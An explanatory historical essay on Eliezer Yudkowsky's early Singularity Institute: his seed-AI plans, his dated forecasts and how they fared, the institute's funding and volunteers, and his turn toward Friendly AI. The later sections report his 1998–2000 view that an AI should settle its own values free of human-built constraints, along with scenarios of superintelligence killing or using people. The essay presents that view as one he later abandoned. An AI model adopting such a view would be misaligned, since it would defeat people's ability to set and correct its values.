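The most capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are large neural networks, which engineers train instead of designing part by part. The engineers write a fairly short program that sets up billions of adjustable numbers and changes them little by little so that the network gets better at predicting enormous amounts of text. Further training rewards the network for doing tasks well. The network learns about cash flow, for example, from the text and tasks it is trained on, without anyone writing a module for it.

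In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand, and concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" (quoted in Hall 2007). He suggested building a simple machine and teaching it. The institute also intended to teach its AI, but only after programmers had designed the parts of its mind.

In *Levels*, Yudkowsky had been scornful of neural networks. He thought it was wrong to claim that early ones shared the architecture of even an earthworm's brain, let alone a human's. He had a point about the early networks. He may also have been right that intelligence needs many specialised parts, since a trained network can develop a complicated internal structure. But he wrongly assumed that people would have to design those parts. His own main example, the human mind, came from evolution, a simple process that involved no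 understanding of what it produced. Training is another such process, and it turned out to be much faster.

Modern systems do resemble the Plan in one respect, since programming was among their first commercial uses. In January 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) asked a language model to write a program in a new programming language, and the result did not compile. He then gave the task to Claude Code, a coding tool built on such a model. It read the language's example programs and the error messages and produced a version that worked, without needing a language like Flare to help it understand code.

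These systems can also help their engineers write the software that trains the next ones, which is a form of the feedback Yudkowsky was looking for. But they do not improve themselves by reading and rewriting their own source code, as Elisson was supposed to. Most of a network's abilities are stored in billions of numbers, which neither its engineers nor the network can read as a programmer reads a program.

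## When did the institute expect seed AI, and how did its forecasts fare?

Between 1996 and 2002, Yudkowsky gave dates from 2005 to 2021 for the arrival of seed AI or the Singularity, and all of those years passed without either. Some of the dates were forecasts, and others were targets for a project that had no money yet. He chose the targets to fall before the year when he expected nanotechnological weapons to arrive.

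Suppose a builder wants to finish a roof by June because the rains usually start in July, but privately expects to need until September. June is his target, July his deadline and September his forecast. Missing the June target wouldn't show bad judgement, because he never expected to meet it, but his forecast was bad if the roof still isn't finished two years later.

The statements in the table are all Yudkowsky's. Neither of the Atkinses seems to have published a date.

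| When he wrote it | What he wrote | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996, later revised | Computers and the human brain "match in: 2021", but he would "like to do it sooner" | Extrapolation from hardware, and a wish |
| 1 September 1999 | AI in 2020 if he is "not running things"; he would like it by 2005 | Unaided forecast, and a wish |
| 18 October 1999 | Seed AI and the Singularity both arrive on 8 January 2008 | Hope |
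| 1 January 2000 | "the target date is 2010", if work starts soon | Target |
| The Plan, 2000 (revised April 2001) | Target of 2010, with 2005 preferable | Target set by a deadline |
| The same | AI in 2020 at the current pace | Unaided forecast |
| 17 January 2001 | About 2008, with a range that "still goes up to 2020" | Forecast that relies on his own project |
| 2001 | Between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Forecast that relies on his own project |
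| 22 January 2002 | 2005–2020, more likely 2008–2015 | Forecast |

### The extrapolation to 2021

The oldest forecast comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky first wrote at seventeen. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* describes the essay's method as hardware extrapolation combined with a simple model of AIs improving their own hardware. The blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* reproduces the calculation.

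Yudkowsky started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. He assumed that each doubling takes two years of research, and asked what would happen once AIs were doing the research. The first doubling after they reached human level would take two calendar years. They would then think twice as fast and finish the next two years of work in one, and the doubling after that would take six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, approaches four years, when computing speed would in theory become infinite.

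Yudkowsky put figures for the computers of the day and the processing power of the brain into the series, and got 2021. AI Impacts takes this as the date of the Singularity. He may have meant that computers would match the brain in 2021, in which case the series gives a date of about 2025 for the Singularity. The Singularity didn't happen in either year.

The calculation was a weak basis for a forecast because it deals only with speed. A computer fast enough to run a mind is of little use until someone knows what program to run on it. Even a very fast researcher would have to wait for a factory to make the next chip, so the later doublings could hardly shrink to weeks unless factories sped up too. By 1999, Yudkowsky was basing his forecast on how long AI research would take.

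### The unaided forecast of 2020

In September 1999, a subscriber to the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky where his figure of 2020 came from. Yudkowsky answered that he thought AI researchers would need that long "to think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". The Plan used the same figure as its CRNS date for AI, the year AI would arrive at the current pace with no intervention.

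In the Plan, Yudkowsky admitted that he was not explaining where his CRNS numbers came from, and suggested that he might someday write a separate page about them. He also didn't name a test that would show whether AI had arrived.

If the forecast meant an AI that could redesign itself past the human level, it was wrong. The error is slightly worse because the forecast assumed no intervention, and the enormous growth in AI investment during the 2010s should have brought the date forward. Even so, 2020 was the most sensible of his dates. If AI systems begin to improve themselves without much human help by 2030, he will have been off by ten years on a forecast made about twenty years ahead, which is a forgivable error in this field.

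His contemporaries' forecasts are hard to compare with his because their dates haven't passed. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom argued in 1997 that superintelligence was plausible in the first third of the twenty-first century, and added in 2008 that he did not put the probability above one half. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029. Bostrom's claim is also much harder to prove wrong, since superintelligence could have been plausible in that period even if it doesn't arrive.

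### The targets of 2005, 2008 and 2010

The most precise date, 8 January 2008, was a hope described in *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999). Its entry for 1999 to 2007 is "Nothing much happens." For 2008, it imagines a custom called Planetary Computing Day, on which everyone in the world donates spare computer time to a charity. The Singularity Institute, which started the custom in this story, asks for January's turn and uses it to run a seed AI. The AI breaks through its last bottleneck at 9 a.m. US Eastern time. An hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement to make an assembler, and at 2 p.m. the Singularity happens across the planet.

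He listed this under the heading "hoped-for timeline", so it would be unfair to score it as a prediction. Even the year may come partly from the post's title, since a hundred months after October 1999 is February 2008.

The official target was two years later, in 2010. Yudkowsky gave that date when he announced the Plan, assuming that work would start soon. In the Plan itself, he preferred 2005 but wrote that the target was "not the most likely date". He considered it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly. He wrote that people could count on neither finishing by 2005 nor having until 2020.

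He made the same distinction in an undated statement from after the founding, saying he had a target date for the Singularity and was not "projecting" it at all. He would have liked the date to be 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting it if somebody gave him $100 million a year. The institute hoped to finish in about 2008.

He never received a hundred million dollars a year, and in 2004 the institute was still looking for donors to match $10,000. The missed target therefore doesn't test his claim about what a well-funded project could do. The money probably would not have been enough, because the institute lacked a theory precise enough to program from, but that doubt is based on the state of its research rather than on the missed target.

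He had wanted AI by 2010 because he expected nanoweapons by then. They did not come, which happened to give him more time. The deadline was based on a mistaken forecast about nanotechnology, so missing it doesn't count against his views on AI either.

### How the target became a forecast

Yudkowsky's dates cannot be defended as mere targets after January 2001, when he made a forecast. That month, Jim Fehlinger, another subscriber, remarked that the Singularity kept getting closer. As Fehlinger remembered it, Yudkowsky had first expected it in 2035, then in 2025, and was now talking about 2008, before Fehlinger would have paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky warned him not to count on escaping the mortgage, because the range still extended to 2020, but called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity".

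This forecast was also a large change from the Plan. In September 1999, Yudkowsky's best guess for when AI would arrive without his help was 2020, but sixteen months later 2020 was the latest date in his range. He gave four reasons for moving his dates earlier, and they vary widely in quality.

His main reason for the earlier date was his own work. He had once pictured the whole human race networking its computers to build a seed AI, but had now "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers linked together. This was still only a theory, and the institute had no working AI to test it on.

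He also argued that because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, the brain has to use huge numbers of them in parallel to do what a fast computer could do one operation at a time. A spreadsheet running on a 200-hertz processor would need massively parallel hardware too. He therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

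If computing speed doubles every two years, as he had assumed in "Staring into the Singularity", cutting the hardware requirement by a factor of 1,000 brings the date forward by about 20 years, and a factor of 10,000 by about 27. His argument about neurons could therefore mean that the necessary hardware already existed, instead of being expected in the 2020s. The argument has some merit, since some of what the brain does in parallel might be faster to do in series. But he offered no program that did a brain's work with so little computing power, and such a large gap between the estimates should have led him to give a much wider range of dates.

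He also thought that nanotechnology had moved "waay faster" than he had expected, and that cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the idea of the Singularity had too, to a lesser extent. The last reason was that he had changed his question from how ludicrous it was to think he would ever collect a Social Security pension to when he needed to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity. The new question is sensible for planning, but it draws attention to the earliest date that matters without giving evidence that the date is likely.

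A similar forecast from 2001 became well known later because Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, quoted it. Yudkowsky expected the institute's final-stage AI to "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. In January 2002, a subscriber asked whether he still stood by an earlier prediction. Yudkowsky could not remember making it, but gave his current range as 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". (The subscriber thought that in January 2001 he had said 2008 to 2025. If he was thinking of the reply to Fehlinger, he had misread it, because Yudkowsky mentioned 2025 there only to dismiss it.)

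These are the misses that count against Yudkowsky, because the forecasts did not depend on his first receiving a hundred million dollars, and the Singularity did not arrive even within a range he had widened to be safe. He later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outward until the Singularity no longer seemed very likely to fall outside them.

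One such miss could be bad luck, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges miss one time in ten. His range for nanotechnology, which also ended in 2020, was also too early. But the two misses shouldn't count as separate failures, because he used the speed of nanotechnology as a reason to expect AI sooner. It is more worrying that he became much more confident in his dates in the year he worked out a theory, without having seen any of it run.

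Yudkowsky last edited the surviving text of the Plan in April 2001, three months after his reply to Fehlinger, but he left in the sentence saying that the target was not the most likely date. That sentence can make him seem more cautious in 2001 than he was.

### Why the dates stopped

The dated forecasts seem to end in January 2002. The institute does not appear to have announced that it would stop giving dates, so the reason has to be inferred.

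Loss of confidence in the theory does not explain the first few years well. In about 2003, Yudkowsky wrote on his recruitment page, "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", that the institute had a deeper theory than the one in *Levels* and that a few brilliant people might be enough to carry it out. Garfinkel quotes him as writing there that "the theory of AI is a lot easier than the practice". The passages that Garfinkel and jefftk quote do not mention a year, although one would have helped applicants decide whether to change careers.

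The institute's 2004 policy is a more likely cause. Once the institute had promised not to start building an AI until it could show the result would be safe, any date for its own project depended on a problem nobody had solved. It also had less reason to name a target date as the deadline behind it became less pressing. A simpler possibility is that 2005 was approaching and the institute had nothing to show.

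When Yudkowsky gave dates again years later, he put his median at about 2035, mentioned that a colleague's was about 2080, and wrote that neither of them thought they could predict even the decade of the event.

### The expected jump

Yudkowsky was more confident about how a seed AI would develop than about when. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered the philosopher Max More, a leading Extropian, who had no doubt that people would eventually build a human-level AI but did not see why it should immediately become vastly superhuman.

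Yudkowsky's answer used three quantities: a seed AI's computing power, the efficiency with which it uses that power, and the intelligence that results from both. If the AI becomes slightly more intelligent, it can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again without new hardware. Whether this continues depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence brings (de/di, in his notation). When de/di is close to zero, the AI gets stuck at what he called a bottleneck. When each gain leads to another at least as large, the AI has passed what he called the "Transcend Point".

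He guessed that the last bottleneck would come when the AI could speed up its code but did not yet understand its own architecture. Eurisko had stopped at about that point, since it could not program itself to deal with new subjects. Once an AI did understand its architecture, he expected "a sharp snap upwards" that would start below human intelligence and quickly exceed it.

Part of his reason was that an AI with human abilities would also have a computer's speed. He imagined a Kasparov combined with Deep Blue, who could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and pause for a fraction of a second while Deep Blue examined a million moves.

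Yudkowsky then gave a stronger version of More's argument, which was that human beings might all be at roughly the same level of intelligence because every mind gets stuck there. He replied that people do not wire their own brains. Their genes set up a process that does, and that process is not intelligent in the way a person is, so the human plateau may not apply to a mind that can redesign itself. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that an AI would avoid a plateau of its own. He accepted that an AI might remain at the human level for years if the three quantities happened to balance, but he thought ten years was the upper limit.

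Ten years later, Yudkowsky's view was much the same. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Garfinkel describes at length, he imagined a small team with some new insights building an AI in a basement that could reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, he suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", meaning roughly data.

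The record up to October 2026 fits Hanson better on this point. Garfinkel reached the same conclusion in 2022, though he noted that Hanson hadn't foreseen deep learning either. AI improved over many years through larger networks, more data and far more chips, rather than through a sudden breakthrough in a basement after years of quiet. Companies were selling it to the public long before anyone claimed a Singularity.

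Yudkowsky's guess about architecture also looks wrong for the systems people have built. A capable language model can explain the code that defines a large neural network's architecture and suggest changes to it, but this has not set off a snap, or sudden jump in intelligence. The AI he imagined in 1998 could rewrite itself and be smarter a moment later. Because a neural network's abilities come from training, testing whether a new architecture is better usually requires another expensive training run.

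The idea of feedback has done better, since AI systems now do some of the work of developing their successors. It is much harder to tell whether the process would sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy, this requires k to stay above one. Rising capabilities alone cannot show that it does, because the laboratories have also been adding chips, money and people. A fair test would hold those inputs fixed and check whether each generation of AI still made the next improvement as large or as easy as the last.

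A sudden takeoff remains possible. Yudkowsky always expected a slow period before it, and the state of AI in 2026 could be what the world looks like near the end of that period. But the evidence counts against a takeoff that begins well below human ability, in a small project that hardly anyone has noticed.

### What the forecasts say about Yudkowsky's judgement

People argued about these old dates in 2022, after Yudkowsky published an essay, "Death with Dignity", in which he treated human extinction by AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought many readers were frightened because Yudkowsky had written it. He argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk more weight than that of any other clever person who had thought about AI for a long time.

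He saw a habit of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence. His two clearest examples were the predictions that nanotechnology would probably cause extinction and that the institute had a substantial chance of building a general AI before 2010. He called his examples cherry-picked and gave about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

Garfinkel's description of the second example is fair, but only because he took the example from 2001. That forecast, "probably around 2008 or 2010", came with no warning that the date was unlikely. Yudkowsky had given such a warning about the Plan's target of 2010, and he could have pointed to it if Garfinkel had used that target instead.

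Yudkowsky was only twenty when he published the Plan and twenty-two when he gave the January 2002 forecast, so his youth is an obvious defence. One commenter compared the nanotechnology prediction to the kind of silly high school essay that could embarrass almost anyone. Garfinkel later rejected the comparison, arguing that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to prevent it, and spend years working there. He also thought Yudkowsky's old belief was strikingly similar to his new one, which made it more relevant than an ordinary youthful mistake.

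I think this answers the objection as far as confidence is concerned.

 Youth explains a mistake better than it explains away a pattern, and what matters is whether the pattern continued.

Yudkowsky's defenders can also point out that he repudiated his early work, telling readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as written by a different person with the same name. The January 2002 forecast falls just after that cut-off, although Garfinkel describes a broader disavowal of everything before 2003. Garfinkel objected that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he mostly explained why he had taken so long to worry about unfriendly AI. Garfinkel could not find him drawing a lesson about overconfident forecasts.

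There is some evidence that he learned a lesson. A median of 2035 with decades of uncertainty on either side is a much less precise forecast than 2008 to 2015. But near-certainty about extinction is at least as bold as anything he wrote in 2001, so he may have become more careful only about dates.

Another critic, whose reply appears with Garfinkel's reflections, objected that counting errors is a bad way to judge people because it rewards those who say little. The critic argued that anyone who breaks new ground will get things wrong, and that most people with cleaner records have simply never made a large claim. The critic agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought his record should make people take his general ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's, even if they ignore his exact probabilities.

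Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was original, but replied that being original is different from being well calibrated. He said his readers already took the risk from AI seriously and needed to know whether it was closer to 5% or 99%. He also conceded that he had not done enough to defend his main claim and should have explained how he chose his examples.

The table helps with the selection problem because it includes hopes and targets as well as the failures Garfinkel picked. Every actual forecast in it was too early. That is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's dates and a weaker reason to discount his confidence on other subjects. It matters little to his arguments about what a superintelligence would do, which could be right even if he was wrong by decades about when one would exist.

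## Who staffed, funded and volunteered for the institute before 2004?

Yudkowsky seems to have been the project's only full-time staff member during the years when he was forecasting that it would produce a seed AI by about 2008. The institute hired its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004. Until then, it depended on the Atkinses, a few other donors, and volunteers who worked in their spare time.

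The 2005 Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky* describes the institute as "primarily existing as an online entity". Even in May 2004, the institute's first bulletin listed an Atlanta telephone number for the institute and a Missouri number for its new director.

### Who drew a salary

The most detailed account of Yudkowsky's pay is *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's examination of the institute's tax returns, posted on LessWrong. The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants for his work on AI from 2002 to 2005, and first reported his pay as a salary in 2006. In its 2004 bulletin, the institute called what he lived on a "subsistence salary". He would get $20,000 in all if the institute found donors to match the $10,000 it was asking for that spring.

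According to *SIAI*, the returns also state that no "public funds" went into these grants, because Yudkowsky was an officer of the charity as well as its researcher. This is weak evidence about who supported him, since it may only mean that the institute used no government money. If "public funds" means donations from the general public, then insiders must have been paying him, and the Atkinses are the obvious candidates. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2004 appeal to the public to pay his salary.

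It is less clear whether the institute paid Dmitriy Myshkin, who led the Flare programming language project from July 2001. The Wikipedia article describes Emerson as the institute's second full-time employee, so if Yudkowsky was the first, Myshkin was not employed full-time before Emerson. The 2002 research grants all went to Yudkowsky, even though the institute had not yet officially cancelled Flare. Myshkin could have been paid for part-time or contract work, but he was more likely a volunteer.

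The same count is hard to reconcile with the role of Christian Rovner, whom the institute appointed as volunteer coordinator on 6 September 2002, according to Timelines. The Wikipedia article says that he joined as a "full-time Volunteer Coordinator", but later describes Emerson as only the second full-time employee. Both statements can be true if Rovner worked full-time without being an employee. The 2004 bulletin supports this reading, since it thanks him under "Volunteer Contributions" for making "tangible progress each week for eight weeks", which would be odd praise for someone on a full-time salary. Alternatively, he may have started full-time in 2002 and cut back later.

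### Did funding double every year?

For 2002, 2003 and 2004, the institute filed Form 990-EZ, a shorter tax return for small charities. The IRS's *Short Form Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2002, 2003) restricts the form to organisations with gross receipts (everything that comes in, before expenses) of less than $100,000 and total assets of less than $250,000. The institute therefore took in less than $100,000 in both 2002 and 2003. It also spent less than that each year, because *SIAI* found that it ran a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2007.

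The surpluses were small. The institute had about $32,450 at the end of 2004, and since it had added to its savings that year, it must have had less at the end of 2003, after more than three years of operation.

In Yudkowsky's Plan, the "skeleton" stage needed at most $12,000, and the short-term stage began at roughly $100,000. The institute had outgrown the skeleton stage, but its yearly income was still too low for the short-term stage.

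The Wikipedia article is more cheerful, describing 2002 as the institute's best year so far, "with funding levels doubling every year since the inception of the organization". The article often reads as though a supporter wrote it (the institute's appearance at a 2003 conference is "yet another strong showing"), but the claim is compatible with the tax limits. If the institute received $80,000 in 2002, for example, doubling would mean $40,000 in 2001 and $20,000 in 2000. Income could not then have doubled again in 2003, because $160,000 was far too much for the short form. For the doubling to continue through 2003, income in 2002 had to be below $50,000.

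Even if the claim is true, it is weak evidence of how fast support was growing. There are only two year-to-year comparisons from 2000 to 2002, and both are biased toward the later year. The institute existed for only five months of 2000 and did not accept donations until April 2001, so even a steady flow of gifts would have made the 2002 total about a third larger than the 2001 total.

For the years after 2002, *SIAI* describes donations as growing "steadily", with a marked increase only from 2006. That doesn't sound like doubling. I suspect funding did roughly double at first, from a very low base, and then grew more slowly. The exact totals are in the returns, which MIRI lists for every year from 2000.

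### Two months of donations

The Singularity Institute published the names of its donors for March and April 2004 and the amounts they gave. The table assumes that each monthly donor gave in both months.

| Donors | Amount over the two months | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 | 76% |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 | 13% |
| Five monthly donors ($280 a month between them) | $560 | 6% |
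| Michael Wilson and an anonymous donor ($200 each) | $400 | 4% |
| Total | $9,160 | |

At this rate the institute would have received about $55,000 in a year, but most of the money came from Evans. Without his gift the total is $2,160, or about $13,000 a year, which is less than the $20,000 the institute hoped to raise for Yudkowsky's salary alone.

The monthly donations were almost as concentrated. Jason Joachim gave $150 a month and David Hansen $100, while the other three donors gave $10 each. Joachim was also the first to pledge matching money for Yudkowsky's salary, offering $2,000.

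These two months may not be typical of the earlier years, because Emerson had just started and part of his job was raising money. The institute probably raised less from the public in an ordinary month of 2002 or 2003, though the Atkinses may have been giving more.

The institute had few large donors and also sought small donations. In October 2002 it added a page called "Why Small Donations Matter" to its website, and in the 2004 bulletin it asked everyone who agreed with its aims to give regularly, whether they could afford $10 or $1,000.

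Some donors later became much more important to the institute. Michael Wilson, who gave $200, is probably the British software engineer of that name whom the institute announced as its second researcher soon afterwards, on 1 June 2004. Edwin Evans, who gave $7,000 in 2004, is very likely the cofounder of Linc Global whom MIRI now lists among the donors who have each given at least $500,000. In the winter of 2010–11, someone named Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, matched other people's donations up to $125,000.

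*SIAI* reports that the institute relied surprisingly heavily on a few big donors, when many small gifts had been expected. The paper mostly covers the years after 2005, when the sums were much larger, but the pattern was already there in the spring of 2004.

The lack of money also affected what the institute worked on. The institute said in its bulletin's Q&A that it would take on other projects if it could afford to support them fully. Until then it would concentrate on AI, partly because it thought a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance AI than to advance brain-computer interfaces. The Plan had given this as one of its reasons for choosing AI, and the reason still applied after nearly four years of small budgets.

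### What the volunteers did

The institute made its first organised effort to use volunteers in the autumn of 2002. In September it appointed Rovner, whom volunteers could ask for work. It replaced much of its website on 1 October and announced a mailing list for volunteers on 7 October. In *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, Yudkowsky (2002) listed the new material on the site, including a page on why people should work toward the Singularity, a list of common questions about the institute, and twelve short introductory articles on subjects such as seed AI, activism and uploading.

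By 2004 the volunteers were meeting every Sunday at 7 p.m. Eastern time in a chat room on the institute's own server to plan and assign work. The bulletin thanked nine people, including Rovner, for their help in March and April. If each of them gave five hours a week, which is only a guess, together they worked slightly more hours than one full-time employee.

Most of the volunteer work was publicity. In May 2004 the institute was asking for writers, graphic designers, and people who knew how to make a website rank high in search results. Volunteers could do these jobs in an evening and from anywhere, but the work did little to help build a seed AI.

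This fell far short of the thousand volunteer programmers Yudkowsky had hoped for in January 2000. After the institute shelved Flare, volunteer programmers had no project of their own, though the best could still apply to join the AI team.

Michael Anissimov rose the furthest of the volunteers. He started in about 2002, and in 2003 he gave a talk titled "Accelerating Progress and the Potential Consequences of Smarter than Human Intelligence" at Transvision, the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference, held that year at Yale University. In April 2004 the institute made him its part-time advocacy director, to represent it at conferences and write for a wider audience. He moved to California and began working for it full-time in August 2005. According to Timelines, the institute hired him as media director in early 2009 (he may have left for a while in between), and he left in January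 2013, the month the institute changed its name.

Michael Roy Ames, another of the nine, set up a Canadian branch in 2004. Canadians generally got no tax relief at home for gifts to American charities, but the Canadian tax authority recognised the branch as a charity, so Canadian donors could deduct their gifts to it.

The bulletin also thanks a Tommy McCabe. He is probably the Tom McCabe who wrote a paper on forecasting AI with Anissimov and three others, which the institute counted among its achievements for 2009. Other enthusiasts wrote for the wider movement. Gordon Worley, for example, edited the Singularitarian FAQ.

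These careers show that volunteering could lead to a real position, but they are also the ones that left a record. People who came to a few Sunday meetings and then stopped coming would not appear in it. Rovner, whom the bulletin said the institute felt "blessed" to have, is much harder to trace after 2004.

### What the institute lacked in April 2003

According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list on 30 April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract with a book on rationality. It had long needed a director, since he had never wanted to run it himself. Brian Atkins had the title of "Director", but the institute evidently still needed someone to raise money and manage projects day to day. The institute took another ten months to find Emerson. The delay probably cost it money, since an organisation without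 a full-time fundraiser is unlikely to find many donors outside its own mailing lists.

A director could not fix the shortage of programmers. Yudkowsky's idea of a book makes sense if he was right that very few people were good enough, because a book might reach people he had no way to identify. But he would have to write it himself, and he was the institute's only researcher, so while he was writing, nobody would be paid to work on the theory the programmers were supposed to implement.

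He did publish a long tutorial that year, "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning", on how to revise a belief correctly given new evidence. Timelines presumes that the book became the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality that he wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias and then for LessWrong. He completed them in April 2009, six years after he told SL4 about the plan.

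## Why did Yudkowsky come to see unfriendly AI as the main danger?

Yudkowsky wrote as early as 1998 that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but he did not yet believe that its programmers could do much about it. Between 2000 and 2003, he changed his mind mainly about how much they could do.

Yudkowsky told the story himself in a series of 2008 blog posts, which are written from memory and are very hard on his younger self. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admitted that he couldn't stand reading his old writing, that people who had been present had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure what order the main events came in, "let alone what year". His mailing-list posts from the time are a useful check on his account.

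### The case for hurrying

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument he had used in 1997. It goes roughly like this:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none and every outcome has a value of zero.
2. If every outcome has the same value, no choice can be a mistake. That case drops out of the calculation, and people can act as if life has a meaning.
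3. Philosophers have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans, but a superintelligence could solve it.
4. Any mind that works out what it should do will do it.
5. People should therefore build a superintelligence as soon as possible and let it decide.

He had assumed the fourth step without noticing. The Plan also depends on that step, since the seed AI was to improve itself until "it can decide what to do next".

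The second step is to calculate expected value. If p is the probability that life has a meaning, the expected value of an action is p times its value in that case, plus (1 − p) times zero. The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the choice, however small p is. By the same reasoning, he could tell anyone who warned that the machine would exterminate humanity that either extermination was right, or nothing was right and the critic had no grounds for complaint.

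The two cases leave out another possibility, that no argument would move every possible mind but people still care very much whether they live. A woman who wants to live will still want to live even if no such argument exists. Outcomes then differ in value to her, so this case can't be ignored when deciding what to do. Yudkowsky later diagnosed his mistake in a similar way, saying he had assumed that an argument able to compel any mind was the same thing as what people mean by "right".

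Yudkowsky's writings from the time confirm that he believed in this kind of convergence. In March 1999, he told a sympathetic subscriber that neither of them would do anything irrevocable without enough superintelligence to have reached "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". In his 1998 essay "Singularity Analysis", he gave an 85% chance that, beyond some level of intelligence, rational goals were certain to displace arbitrary ones. He rated the alternative, a superintelligence that kept whatever goals its programmers had given it, "very slightly plausible". He gave the same rating to a scenario in which superintelligences grind people up for atoms but the people's immortal souls survive.

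Yudkowsky was already writing about the danger of superintelligence in 1998, although in 2008 he recalled having regarded progress toward it as purely good, with no hint of danger. In the 1998 essay he wrote that he had no idea what superintelligences would value, and that if they needed atoms and did not consider humans valuable, "we're dead". In March 2000 he said there was "a significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out", but that people had to face that risk eventually, and that facing it sooner would leave less time for something else to wipe them out first.

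Yudkowsky's reasons for doing nothing about this danger are clearest in an exchange with Bostrom in December 1998. Bostrom told him that a very intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad but might not act on that knowledge, as clever and wicked people show. Bostrom therefore wanted to build strong moral drives into any superintelligence, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that if the programmers defined "human" too rigidly, the AI might keep people alive for ever, screaming, and forbid them to change themselves even to relieve their boredom, and he said he would prefer a quick death.

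Yudkowsky thought that any error in an AI's starting values would either cancel out or grow as the AI became more intelligent. He believed the best hope was to have the AI look for correct answers rather than to give it a set of them. He put the chance that built-in values would lead to paradise rather than extermination at 1%. He even thought it would be immoral to make sure that the AI was kind to humans.

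Even after he changed his mind, Yudkowsky still believed that a small mistake in an AI's values could end in catastrophe. In 1998 he had wanted to leave human values out for this reason, but he later concluded that they had to be exactly right.

### Friendliness as insurance

In these posts, Yudkowsky's first clear step away from this position came on 12 March 2000, four months before the institute was founded. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) considered what to do if the goals of advanced minds did not all converge. Programmers might then be able to build a mind with "momentum", a set of instructions it would carry out "for lack of anything better to do". He called it a "Sysop Mind", after the system operator who runs a computer network. It would let den Otter upload himself and become superintelligent, but he could probably affect the outside world only through the Sysop Mind,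 so that he could not harm anyone.

These instructions were for the case that Yudkowsky's old argument had dismissed. He still thought there was a significant probability that "God knows what" would override them. When den Otter asked where Yudkowsky had got his figure of a 30% chance of surviving the AI, he replied that he had pulled it out of thin air.

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled how he had come to take this case seriously. It had occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His first answer was that in a meaningless world it would not be wrong to ignore them. But they would have a reason to oppose his project now and support a rival. He could not bear a conflict over the Singularity, and it would get in the way if life did have a meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would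 presumably rather not die. He didn't want Atkins to be mistaken about what he was helping with.

This story is plausible, but Atkins could hardly have been funding the institute in March 2000 unless he had begun supporting the project before it was incorporated. Yudkowsky may have been remembering a later stage of the same worry. But the motive he described fits the March message well, because in it he was trying to persuade a man who did not believe in objective goals that the AI was still his best choice.

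By September, other subscribers to the Extropians list were asking why an AI would want to be friendly at all. One imagined that it would resent spending time on the puny problems of lesser minds. Yudkowsky answered that this was how an evolved human would feel. Two days later, he explained that the possibility under discussion was that a superintelligence would see no particular difference between people and other matter and would use people "for spare parts", not that it would hate them. He was still optimistic about the solution, and thought that getting a young AI to trust programmers who were adding safeguards "should be doable", provided that the programmers really were friendly.

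In June 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* turned these arguments into a technical subject. He set out the design features an AI would need to be benevolent, and analysed how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. In the abstract, he asked whether an AI's actions would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". The important word is "uncaring", because it describes an AI that is dangerous without being hostile to anyone.

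Yudkowsky had already told den Otter that he expected an AI to have no point of view of its own by default, and to be as likely to favour den Otter, or "some quark somewhere", as itself. This gives less reason to fear a robot rebellion, but such an AI could still be indifferent to people, since it would have no bias toward them either.

According to his 2008 account, Yudkowsky regarded Friendliness in 2001 mainly as a precaution. He thought programmers should choose a design they knew would be Friendly over one they were unsure about. He did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Because he saw Friendly AI as only a backup for the unlikely event that life was meaningless, he could raise his doubts from 10% to 20% without having to admit that he had been wrong. The April 2001 revision of his Principles, which mixes doubt and haste,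 fits this account.

### The optimisation process

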